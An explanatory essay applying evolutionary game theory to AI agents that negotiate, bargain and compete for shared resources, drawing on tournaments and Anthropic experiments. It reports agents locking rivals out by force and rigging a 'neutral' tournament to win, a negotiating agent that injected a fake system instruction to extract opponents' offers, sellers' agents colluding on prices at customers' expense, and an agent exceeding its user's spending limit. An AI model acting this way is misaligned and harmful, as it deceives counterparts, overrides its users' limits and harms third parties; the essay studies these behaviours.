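| Force | One agent locked the others out | A hawk wins a fight |
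| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | Doves yield to a hawk |
| Truce | All agents agreed to stop or on a way to decide | Doves share, or agents obey a signal |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end | A war of attrition that nobody has left |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

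In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. But in some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, the truce came after one agent had won by force and then given the others their access back. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can resort to force more quickly.

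In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep the fastest version of the program. The tournament assigned roles as a coin toss would, except that the agents could influence the odds. The agent using the programming language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

The contest resembles hawk-dove in that only one agent could get what it wanted, and an agent that insisted stood to lose if the others insisted too. As in a war of attrition, the agents could keep fighting for as long as time allowed. But Anthropic didn't assign payoffs to the outcomes, so there is no V or C from which to predict how common aggression would be. With three agents, two could also join forces against the third, which the two-player models don't cover.

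The biggest difference is that no selection took place. Each of the 120 episodes started with fresh copies of the same model, and agents that did well in one episode did not become more common in the next. The 98 per cent therefore measures how Mythos 5 behaves towards copies of itself, not the share of peaceful agents at which a population would settle.

Each model met only copies of itself, so the experiment didn't test for invasion. An agent that always uses force might do very well among agents that look for a truce, or those agents might work together to exclude it. Mixing the models within an episode would show which happens.

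How users judge the result would also matter. A user who only checks whether the program now runs in the right language would consider an agent that locked out its rivals a success and one that agreed to a truce and asked for help a failure. If users chose agents this way, they could make force more common even though it harms them as a group.

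## Greedy and modest demands in bargaining

A negotiating agent can ask for part of the prize, such as 60 per cent, whereas a hawk asks for all of it and a dove asks for nothing in particular. The Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, allows for such partial demands. Two agents simultaneously name the share they want. If the shares add up to no more than the whole, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. In the bicycle sale, with $200 at stake, demands of $120 and $80 both succeed, while demands of $120 and $100 leave both agents with nothing.

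In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms analyses a version with three demands. Modest agents ask for a third of the prize, fair agents for half and greedy agents for two thirds. Each entry is the share that the agent in that row receives.

| | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
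| **Fair** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Greedy** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If there are only modest and greedy agents, bargaining is a hawk-dove game. A modest agent gets 1/3 of the prize from everyone. A greedy agent gets 2/3 from modest agents and nothing from other greedy ones, so the two types earn the same when half of the population is greedy. Everyone then averages 1/3, and a third of the prize is wasted on average. Most of the waste comes from greedy pairs, who make up a quarter of negotiations and lose the whole prize. Modest pairs make up another quarter and leave a third of the prize unclaimed, which adds a twelfth of the prize to the average waste.

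A lone fair agent can't invade this mixture because it succeeds only against the modest half of the population, so it averages 1/4 while the residents average 1/3. Agents with other fixed demands can't invade either. One that asks for less than a third gets less than a third, one that asks for between a third and two thirds succeeds half the time and so averages less than a third, and one that asks for more always fails.

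The mixture doesn't require agents that always make the same demand. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) point out in *Models and Reality* that asking for one third or two thirds with equal probability is also an evolutionarily stable strategy. They add that in a finite population this strategy is more robust than a mix of modest and greedy agents.

A population of fair agents is also stable. Its members get half each, while a modest newcomer gets a third and a greedy newcomer gets nothing. The payoffs are the same as those that sustain the wasteful mixture of greedy and modest agents, but here nothing is wasted and no agent is aggressive.

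### Why the starting composition matters

Fair agents fail to reach a deal only with greedy ones, so they earn more than modest agents when less than a third of the population is greedy. Greedy agents earn more than modest ones when more than half of the population is modest. If one half is modest, one third greedy and one sixth fair, all three types earn 1/3 and the mix stays the same, but Skyrms shows that this equilibrium is unstable.

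Under the replicator equation, a population always becomes entirely fair if less than half of its agents are modest and less than a third are greedy. If both shares are above those limits, the fair agents die out. For example, a market with 48 per cent modest, 30 per cent greedy and 22 per cent fair agents ends up entirely fair, while one with 52 per cent modest, 35 per cent greedy and 13 per cent fair agents ends up as a mixture of modest and greedy agents. If only one share is above its limit, the outcome has to be calculated. Modest agents never cause an impasse, but their presence allows greedy agents to survive.

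Skyrms's figures imply that a small deviation from the rest point doubles about every 11 units of time, so all three demands could coexist in nearly constant proportions for a long time before one or two disappeared.

*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) used 100,000 simulations from random starting compositions to estimate how often each outcome arises when agents divide ten dimes and can ask for any whole number of them. In general, if greedy agents ask for a share d and modest agents ask for 1 − d, all agents in the mixture receive 1 − d on average, and a fraction (2d − 1)/d of them are greedy. The last three columns are calculated from these formulas.

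| Demands that survive | Share of runs | Greedy agents | Average payoff | Prize wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 62.2% | none | 5 dimes | 0% |
| 4 and 6 | 27.5% | 33% | 4 dimes | 20% |
| 3 and 7 | 8.8% | 57% | 3 dimes | 40% |
| 2 and 8 | 1.5% | 75% | 2 dimes | 60% |
| 1 and 9 | 0.04% | 89% | 1 dime | 80% |

Averaged over all the runs, the waste is about 10 per cent. It would be smaller if demands could vary in smaller steps, because the most common mixture is always the one closest to an equal split. When agents divide a hundred pennies, that mixture has demands of 49 and 51 and wastes only 2 per cent. The share of runs that end with every agent making the fair demand stays between 57 and 63 per cent however finely the prize can be divided. These percentages assume that every starting composition is equally likely, but in a market of AI agents the starting composition depends on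 which agents developers release.

Occasional experiments or mistakes can move a population from one outcome to another. The economist Peyton Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the fair state, because that state is harder to leave. But reaching the fair state can take an extremely long time. In a population of 10,000 with demands of 4 and 6, fair agents start to earn more than modest ones only when greedy agents fall below 20 per cent. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that for that to happen, 1,334 greedy agents would have to ask for 5 at the same time.

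### Neighbours and assortment

Fair agents do much better when agents bargain only with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a square grid. In each round, every agent bargained with the eight agents around it, then copied the most successful of these neighbours if that neighbour had done better than it had. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 rounds on average. In the other runs, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 agents had been fair at the start.

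A cluster of fair agents grows when it borders on agents asking for 4 and 6. A fair agent just inside the edge gets 5 dimes from each of its eight neighbours, for a total of 40. A greedy agent at the edge gets nothing from its three fair neighbours, so it totals only 30 even if its other five neighbours are all modest. Agents at the edge therefore copy the fair ones. An agent that asks for 9 can total 45 in the same position, and its neighbours copy it. But then it is surrounded by other agents that ask for 9, and the fair agents soon spread back.

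When Alexander and Skyrms kept the copying rule but gave every agent eight random opponents each round, fair division won only 68 per cent of the time, so the copying rule doesn't explain the result. The result also doesn't carry over to every contest, since local interaction can hurt cooperators in the snowdrift game. In bargaining, fair agents can form solid clusters because the best reply to a fair agent is to be fair.

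Assortment helps fair agents for the same reason. With assortment r, a rare fair agent in the greedy-modest mixture averages 1/4 + r/2, which exceeds the residents' 1/3 when r is above 1/6. In Skyrms's example, with r = 0.2, every population that includes some fair agents becomes entirely fair.

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that greedy agents have no reason to meet each other. When they simulated populations in which only fair agents sought out their own type, the mixture of greedy and modest agents became stable again. When greedy agents also avoided each other, the range of starting populations that led to this mixture grew by about two thirds. It grew by a further 13 per cent when being choosy about partners carried a penalty that modest agents didn't incur.

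This objection has some force for AI agents. A greedy agent that can see which product it is dealing with can leave as soon as it meets another greedy agent and look for a more accommodating one. If this makes greedy agents a fifth less likely to bargain with each other than they would be by chance, their share of the mixture rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

### Group labels

Visible labels can turn the mixture into a fixed division between groups. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated agents that ask for 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Each agent remembers what its last few opponents asked for and usually makes the demand that would do best against them, but occasionally chooses at random.

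When the agents all look alike, they either learn to ask for half or fall into what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which they ask for 30 or 70 and average only about a quarter of the prize. Individual agents often switch between the two demands as their memories change. An agent that has met only these two demands has no reason to try 50, because it does better by asking for 70 if its opponents seem likely to ask for 30, and by asking for 30 otherwise.

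A fractious state can last for more than a billion periods. The expected time to reach equal sharing grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. Even with only ten agents that each remember 13 opponents and choose at random one time in ten, it is more than 100,000 periods. Longer memories therefore make a fractious state harder to escape in this model, though they might seem like an improvement in an AI agent.

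Axtell and colleagues then labelled half of the agents dark and half light. The labels had no connection to ability, but agents remembered them and could treat the groups differently. From some random starts, everyone learned to share equally. From others, one group came to ask for 70 from the other, which came to expect this and asked for 30. The group asking for 70 sometimes shared equally among its own members while the other group remained fractious.

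This is the same kind of split as in the house-sale example, where one side of the market always insists. It wastes nothing, since 70 and 30 add up to 100, and the lower group may be no worse off than before. In the greedy-modest mixture with demands of 30 and 70, everyone averages 30, which is also what the lower group gets from the upper one. The upper group gets all of the gains from avoiding impasses. A member of the lower group would only lose by asking for more.

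These divisions last even longer than a fractious state. Axtell and colleagues found that populations with ten agents of each label and memories of ten opponents moved from a class system to equal sharing too rarely to study. Their unlabelled populations had escaped the fractious state in about a thousand periods on average. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, reports that fairness is no longer the expected outcome in models with social groups. Among AI agents, the developer's name could work as a label, even if all the products were equally capable.

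### Objections to the models as explanations of fairness

Skyrms proposed these models as the beginning of an explanation of why people have a sense of justice, a claim he calls modest. He argues that with random matching, the model shows only how fair division could have evolved, because a substantial range of starting mixes of strategies leads to other outcomes.

Critics doubt that human ancestors played this game. D'Arms and colleagues note that it needs a referee who collects both demands and takes the prize away if they are too high. People who divide food or profits usually know each other and can talk. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) maintains that the game captures something quite general about social exchange and matters at least as much as the prisoner's dilemma.

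Barrett and colleagues question whether asking for half amounts to justice. Many people think a larger share should go to whoever needs it more or did more of the work, but the model leaves out both need and work. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that people may split equally in experiments because of something like Hofstadter's superrationality, which has nothing to do with ethics.

The missing referee is less of a problem for software. A platform could ask each side for one final price, complete the sale if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, and cancel it otherwise. If the platform charged the buyer's price, paid the seller's price and kept the difference, it would be running the Nash demand game exactly.

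### Stubborn and flexible bargainers

In most negotiations, an agent can change its demand when it sees what the other side wants. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) compares "obstinate" agents, whose demands never change, with "sophisticated" ones that adapt to their opponent. Agents in his model may recognise each other's strategies.

Suppose a flexible agent takes whatever a stubborn opponent leaves, and two flexible agents split the prize equally. Against stubborn agents that ask for two thirds, the population settles at one third stubborn and two thirds flexible, and everyone averages 4/9 of the prize. This is better than the 1/3 in the greedy-modest mixture because two flexible agents claim the whole prize.

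But flexible agents also give way to larger demands. A newcomer that asks for 90 per cent gets it from two thirds of its opponents, for an average payoff of 0.6, so it spreads. Larger demands leave less for flexible agents. If the newcomer replaces the other stubborn agents, 80 per cent of the population ends up stubborn and the average payoff falls to 0.18. Ellingsen concludes that when the size of the prize is certain, evolution favours stubborn agents that insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

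Uncertainty about the prize gives flexible agents an advantage. For example, buyers and sellers might have $200 to divide half the time and $120 the other half, with only flexible agents able to adjust to the amount. Two stubborn agents that always ask for $100 succeed only when there is $200, so they average $50. A flexible newcomer that bargains with them takes what is left, either $100 or $20, so it averages $60 and can invade. If the prize were always $200, the newcomer would get $100, the same as everyone else.

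Two flexible agents average $80 in this market, but a stubborn one that asks for $110 gets $110 from each of them. A population of flexible agents is therefore open to invasion, as is one in which everyone makes the same stubborn demand. In a working paper also called *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1995) writes that flexibility attracts greediness and that some conflict follows.

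### Delay as the cost of conflict

Recognising a stubborn opponent is difficult if flexible agents can pretend to be stubborn. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied two bargainers, each of whom has a small chance of being truly stubborn and otherwise calculates what is best for itself. As in the reputation models of 1982, a calculating bargainer gains by passing for a stubborn one, so it copies a stubborn demand and waits. Abreu and Gul proved that if both sides can make offers often enough, the bargaining procedure no longer matters and the negotiation becomes a war of attrition.

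Suppose that both sides ask for two thirds, that one agent in ten is stubborn and never yields, and that a deal loses 5 per cent of its value per day. An agent that yields immediately gets one third. If it waits, it loses 5 per cent of that third per day, but it gains another third if its opponent yields first. Waiting and yielding are equally good if the opponent yields at a rate of 5 per cent per day. After 46 days, every calculating agent has yielded, so any two agents still negotiating are both stubborn and will never agree.

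Since yielding on the first day is as good as waiting, a calculating agent averages 1/3 of the prize. Delay uses up about a third of the prize, as much as impasses and unclaimed shares do in the greedy-modest mixture. Making fights more harmful deters hawks, but making delay more harmful doesn't help here. If each day used up twice as much of the prize, the agents would settle twice as fast and lose the same amount overall. Exchanging offers in milliseconds would not reduce this loss either if the agents held out for more rounds.

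Differences in patience reduce delay. If the buyer loses 10 per cent per day and the seller loses 5, the buyer gives way immediately in 68 per cent of negotiations. A calculating seller averages 0.56 and a calculating buyer 0.33. When only one agent in a hundred is truly stubborn, the buyer gives way immediately 90 per cent of the time. Abreu and Gul show that if calculating agents can copy many stubborn demands and truly stubborn agents become very rare, delay disappears and each side's share is inversely proportional to its impatience, so this buyer would get a third of the prize.

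Their model assumes that stubborn agents exist. With equal patience and one stubborn agent in ten, stubborn agents receive an average payoff of 0.330 and calculating ones 0.333, because two stubborn agents never reach a deal. Selection would slowly remove the stubborn agents if calculation itself did not reduce payoffs. In *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (2003), Abreu and Rajiv Sethi assume that it does, however slightly, and find that a stable population must then include some stubborn agents.

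For example, if calculating uses up 1 per cent of the prize per negotiation and some agents are modest, always asking for a third, the population can settle at about 80 per cent calculating, 17 per cent stubborn and 3 per cent modest agents. Each type then averages a third of the prize, after subtracting what calculating uses up. Calculating agents get an extra third of the prize from each modest agent, which just makes up for that loss. Stubborn agents gain the same amount from modest agents but lose it when they meet each other.

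A simple program with a fixed price could persist in the same way alongside an expensive language model that tries to work out what its opponent will accept. The proportions hold only for these three types, and an agent that always asked for half might disrupt them.

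## What AI agents do when they negotiate

In theory, an insistent agent does well until too many of the agents it meets are also insistent. The largest set of negotiations in which to look for this pattern comes from a tournament that MIT researchers held in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, for which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

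In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Participants then saw how their agents had done and could revise their prompts. The final round had 197 agents, 24 of them from people who had missed the first round, and three scenarios: the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent in both roles, such as buyer and seller, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and was told to forget anything it had learned about negotiation and follow only the participant's advice. Differences between agents therefore came almost entirely from the prompts.

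In the two furniture sales, each agent knew what price it could get elsewhere. Its score was the improvement on that price, or zero if the talks failed. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 points if there was no deal. This scoring includes failed talks, which avoids the mistake of averaging only over completed sales.

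Many negotiations ended without a deal. Agents agreed in 75 per cent of negotiations over a table, 69 per cent over employment, 68 per cent over a chair and 63 per cent over a rental. In the chair negotiations, each agent gained an average of $27.64 including failed negotiations, or about $41 per completed sale, so each pair had roughly $80 to divide.

### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (being assertive and pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed well with the model's. The scores describe what participants asked for, which may differ from how the agents behaved.

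The table compares prompts that differ by 50 points on one scale but match on the other, using the coefficients Vaccaro and colleagues report. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Agent's average earnings | 50 points more warmth | 50 points more dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Table, all negotiations | +$6 | – |
| Table, completed deals only | −$6 | – |
| Chair, all negotiations | +$3 | +$3 |
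| Chair, completed deals only | – | +$4 |
| Employment, all negotiations | +112 points | – |
| Employment, completed deals only | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental, all negotiations | +226 points | – |
| Rental, completed deals only | −90 points | – |

Warm agents usually accepted slightly worse terms, but they earned more overall because they reached more deals. Warmth also raised the total value the two sides created, for the same reason. A completed rental contract was worth about 5,500 points to the pair, compared with 1,000 if they failed to agree, and warmth made no significant difference to the total among completed contracts.

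In Vaccaro and colleagues' regressions, dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four scenarios when warmth was held constant. This gives little support to their claim that dominant agents gained less than they might have because they tended to cause impasses. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to fail, but impasses were more clearly linked to a lack of warmth.

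These effects are also small. Together, the warmth and dominance scores explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation in what an agent earned from a single negotiation. Two prompts with the same scores could still produce agents that bargained very differently.

### Being firm without being hostile

Two entries show why it matters to distinguish tone from firmness. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the study, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and so many of its negotiations ended in impasse that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, but also to use everything it learned from listening to get as much as it could from the deal. It reached deals,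 claimed value for itself and left its counterparts satisfied.

Only firmness corresponds to the hawk strategy, since a hawk can insist on the whole prize politely. The doves in the model never walk away from a hawk, whereas agents negotiating against "The Art of the Deal" often did. If agents that would yield to a polite demand refuse a rude one, a hostile agent may earn less than its rivals even when it is the only hostile agent in the population. It would then fail to invade, but a warm agent that is equally firm might succeed.

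A negotiator with very poor alternatives has more reason to yield to a hostile agent. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that such a negotiator may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it. Agents in the tournament had an outside price to fall back on. An agent acting for a user who must sell this week might give way to the hostile tactics that failed in the tournament.

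Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used deception rather than warmth or firmness. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, falsely promising that it would not see the answers. With this information, it became one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart satisfaction. An agent like this could invade an otherwise stable mixture of firm and yielding agents, much as Bully could invade the mixture of Hawk and Mouse.

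The tournament also shows how some people adjust their agents. Among the 157 participants whom the researchers tracked across both rounds, prompts became on average less warm and more dominant after the first results came in, even though warmth was associated with higher earnings in the first round and dominance made no clear difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the shift. People who revise their agents may not move towards whatever earned the most, although the replicator equation assumes they do. One revision is too little to establish a trend, and the final round used different scenarios, so the tougher prompts may not have caused its lower deal rate.

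GPT-4o-mini is also well behind current models. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built from the negotiation exercises of a business-school course, GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken the course. More capable agents might be harder to trick and less likely to abandon a profitable deal because an opponent is rude.

### Why a tournament winner might not spread

Every agent in the final round faced the same 196 opponents, except that no agent faced itself. This makes the ranking fair, but the ranking measures success in only one population. We can't use firm agents' average earnings in that population to predict what would happen if there were more of them.

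Suppose two agents have $80 to divide, and firm and yielding agents average the following amounts. The figures are invented, and the two cases differ only in what happens when two firm agents meet.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm agent against a yielding one | $55 | $55 |
| Yielding agent against a yielding one | $40 | $40 |
| Yielding agent against a firm one | $20 | $20 |
| Firm agent against a firm one | $12 | $25 |

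If half of the field is firm, firm agents win the tournament in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the final ranking which case applies. Firm agents average $33.50 in case A and $40 in case B, while yielding agents average $30. Case A has a stable mixture because the firm agents' advantage disappears once they make up 65 per cent of the field. At 80 per cent, they average $20.60 and yielding agents average $24. Case B has no stable mixture because firm agents earn more at every share and would take over completely.

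The main regressions can't reveal a mixture either, because they estimate the effect of an agent's dominance averaged over all its opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues left out opponents' traits because agents in a round robin all face nearly the same field, so the omission doesn't distort the estimated effect of an agent's own traits. They examined opponents' traits separately as a check. For a mixture, though, dominant opponents must reduce a dominant agent's earnings by more than a yielding agent's, and by enough to reverse which of the two earns more. Showing that dominant opponents reduce earnings in general isn't enough.

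A researcher could get this information from the individual results of a round robin by sorting the agents into firm and yielding types, working out the four averages in the table and calculating what each type would earn at any mix of the two. This wouldn't require a new tournament, since the prompts were fixed and every pair met. Vaccaro and colleagues promised to release the outcomes, prompts and transcripts. The researcher would have to sort the agents by what they did, such as how rarely they conceded, because a high dominance score for the prompt doesn't guarantee a firm bargainer.

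### Stronger models and tougher instructions

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads marketplace that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025, in which Claude agents did all the buying and selling. Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents then negotiated without human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, the participants exchanged the physical goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

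That was one of four parallel runs, and the only one whose deals counted. In two runs, including this one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. There, participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

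Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* also finds that the stronger model gets the better price. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than when the two agents were equally capable.

Opus and Haiku differ in skill, so they don't correspond to hawks and doves, but the invasion test applies to any two types of agent. On Anthropic's estimates, if both the buyer and the seller switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only $0.23, because their advantages would nearly cancel out. Each side would still get a better price by switching, whatever the other side did. No evidence suggests that a lone Haiku agent would do better among Opus agents than they do among themselves, so on price alone Opus should replace Haiku. Haiku could persist if it were sufficiently cheaper to run. This calculation assumes, as Anthropic's regression does, that a stronger model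 has the same advantage against every opponent.

The extra deals may also have partly replaced deals that other participants would have made. The four runs produced 782 deals, or about 196 each. The main run produced 186, slightly below average, even though every participant had Opus.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a split that chance could easily produce. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. If users can't tell that another agent would have got them a better price, they have little reason to switch, and the better bargainer may not spread.

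Some participants asked for friendly negotiation, and others told Claude to make low offers and bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude identify the aggressive instructions from the interviews. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

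The aggressive instructions may still have worked. Asking for a high price is one of the main ways to bargain hard, so adjusting for the asking price may remove part of the instructions' effect. But people who wanted to bargain hard may have owned more valuable things. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the instructions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The agents could follow instructions about style. When one participant asked his agent to be an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it played the part throughout its negotiations, weeping and tipping its hat. Instructions about money may be harder to follow. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay $900. An agent that exceeds its user's limit behaves like a dove, regardless of its instructions.

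Project Deal therefore did not test the main prediction. The mix of models changed from run to run, but the share of participants who wanted aggressive bargaining did not. Failing to reach a deal may also have done an agent little harm, since buyers and sellers were colleagues and the agent could move on to another of the more than 500 items on offer. According to the formula, such small losses should allow a large share of stubborn agents, but also make each one's mistakes hard to see in the results.

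### When restraint harms customers

So far, less aggression has led to fewer failed deals, which benefits the people on both sides, but restraint between competing sellers can lead to higher prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers can buy from the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit.

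When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would only hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

To see how this can hurt customers, suppose the wholesale price is $10 and 100 customers are willing to pay amounts spread evenly between $10 and $20. If competition drives the price down to $10, all of them buy and gain $500 in total. If the sellers hold the price at $15, only 50 customers buy. The sellers make $250, and the customers' gain falls to $125. Of the $375 that customers lose, $250 goes to the sellers. The other $125 goes to nobody, because 50 people who would have paid more than the wholesale price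 don't buy.

An evaluation that measured only the agents' profits would count this as successful cooperation. In a negotiation over a bicycle, both users want the sale, so an agreement benefits both of them. In the pricing game, much of the sellers' gain comes at the expense of customers who have no agent representing them. Those customers benefit when an aggressive seller undercuts the others.

The theory predicts restraint here only if the game is repeated, because a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, like the price war between two firms. With three sellers at $15, each makes about $83 per round. A seller that charges $14.99 makes almost $250 once, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it makes nothing after that. Holding the price is more profitable if the sellers expect more than three rounds, including the current one. With eight sellers, they must expect more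 than eight, because each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit. A public listings board makes the threat of retaliation credible, since everyone sees a price cut at once. The sellers' behaviour then resembles tit-for-tat rather than the unconditional restraint of a dove.

Identical prices can arise without collusion. Competing sellers with the same costs should end up with the same price, just above wholesale, and copies of one model may choose the same price because they reason alike, without trying to restrain competition. To distinguish between collusion, competition and similar reasoning, one needs to know how far the price stays above cost and what happens after one seller cuts it. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion in both versions but doesn't report price levels or how much customers lost, so the evidence of collusion is stronger for the version with a private channel,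 where the agents explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic's game also didn't test whether a hawk could invade a group of colluding sellers, because every seller had the same goal and nobody introduced one committed to undercutting the rest. Such a seller would be a hawk from the other sellers' point of view. They might punish it until its owner withdrew it, or their agreement might collapse, which would benefit customers.

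### Measuring payoffs at different shares

A direct test would put firm and yielding agents in the same market and vary only their proportions, for instance 10, 50 and 90 per cent firm. All the agents should run on the same model and use the same polite tone, and researchers should assign their instructions at random. Otherwise, differences in skill, manners or the goods on sale could look like an effect of firmness. Researchers could then distinguish a mixture of firm and yielding agents, such as the greedy-modest one, from a market in which one type always does better.

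Firm agents should earn more than yielding ones when they make up 10 per cent of the market and less when they make up 90 per cent. If they earn more at both shares, they will tend to take over, at least up to 90 per cent. If they earn less at both, opponents are probably walking away instead of yielding, as they did from "The Art of the Deal". The payoffs have to include failed negotiations, the time they took and the next-best deal each user could still get.

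Such an experiment needs to be large. In the chair negotiations, earnings typically differed by about $31 from the regression's predictions. Estimating the difference between two types to within a standard error of $1 would therefore take roughly 1,900 independent results for each type at each share. Because one agent's negotiations resemble each other, the experiment would also need many differently worded prompts of each type. Project Deal's 782 deals would be too few, but Vaccaro and colleagues recorded 38,612 negotiations over the chair alone.

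## Many agents competing for one shared resource

A negotiation usually involves two agents, but a booking service or charging station may have dozens of users at once. Each user's payoff then depends on how many others try to use the resource at the same time, rather than on what a single opponent does.

Suppose N agents share a resource that can serve at most K of them at once. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If no more than K agents try, each agent that tried gains b. If more than K try, the resource overloads and each agent that tried loses c. An agent that holds back gets 0. For example, seven electric cars might share a circuit that can charge two of them at once and trips if a third plugs in. Trying corresponds to playing hawk and holding back to playing dove, except that if every agent plays dove here, they leave the resource unused instead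 of sharing it.

### How often agents try

If every agent tries with the same probability q, trying and holding back must pay the same at equilibrium, so trying must also pay 0 on average. An agent that tries succeeds if at most K − 1 of the other N − 1 agents try too. If this happens with probability P, the agent expects bP − c(1 − P), which is zero when

P(at most K − 1 of the other N − 1 try) = c/(b + c).

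With two agents and a capacity of one, the left side is 1 − q, so q = b/(b + c). The general formula for two-player contests gives the same result.

For the seven cars, the left side is the probability that at most one of the other six plugs in, which is (1 − q)⁶ + 6q(1 − q)⁵. The table shows the results when the loss from an overload equals the gain from access, and when it is four times as large.

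| | c = b | c = 4b |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each agent tries (q) | 26% | 14% |
| Rounds with an overload | 27% | 6% |
| Attempts that fail | 50% | 20% |
| Agents served per round, out of a possible 2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The share of attempts that fail is b/(b + c), whatever the capacity. If an operator adds capacity but still can't serve everyone, agents try more often until the same share of attempts fails. In a large group, where one agent hardly affects the total, overloads also occur in about b/(b + c) of rounds. If c equals b, a hundred travel assistants that share a service with a capacity of sixty would each try about 60 per cent of the time and together overload it in nearly half of all rounds.

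At this equilibrium, the agents gain nothing from the resource on average, because overloads cancel out the benefits of access. When c equals b, the seven cars would gain a total of 0.59b per round if each tried only 14 per cent of the time. As in the hawk-dove game, agents that each do what is best for themselves are more aggressive than is best for the group.

### Random restraint and fixed roles

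Independent agents sometimes overload a resource even if the average number trying to use it equals its capacity. If each of the seven cars tries with probability 2/7, two try on average, which is the capacity. But three or more try in 32 per cent of rounds, and one or none in 36 per cent.

This variation matters less in large groups. With seven agents and a capacity of two, the number that try typically differs from the average by 1.2, or 60 per cent of the capacity. With 700 agents and a capacity of 200, it differs by about 12, or 6 per cent of the capacity. A small percentage of spare capacity is therefore more effective at preventing overload in a large system, provided that the agents don't respond by trying more often.

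It also helps only if they choose independently. If seven copies of one model always made the same choice as each other, plugging in with the same probability of 2/7, they would overload the circuit in 29 per cent of rounds, slightly less often than independent agents do. But all seven would be plugged in during every overload, and the circuit would go unused in the other rounds.

A fixed split avoids both problems. If two cars always try to charge and the other five never do, the circuit serves two cars in every round and never trips. No car gains by switching, since one of the two would give up b and one of the five would overload the circuit and lose c. But the same two cars gain b in every round, and the other five never charge. Taking turns would let each car charge in two of every seven rounds, but the cars would need to agree on an order.

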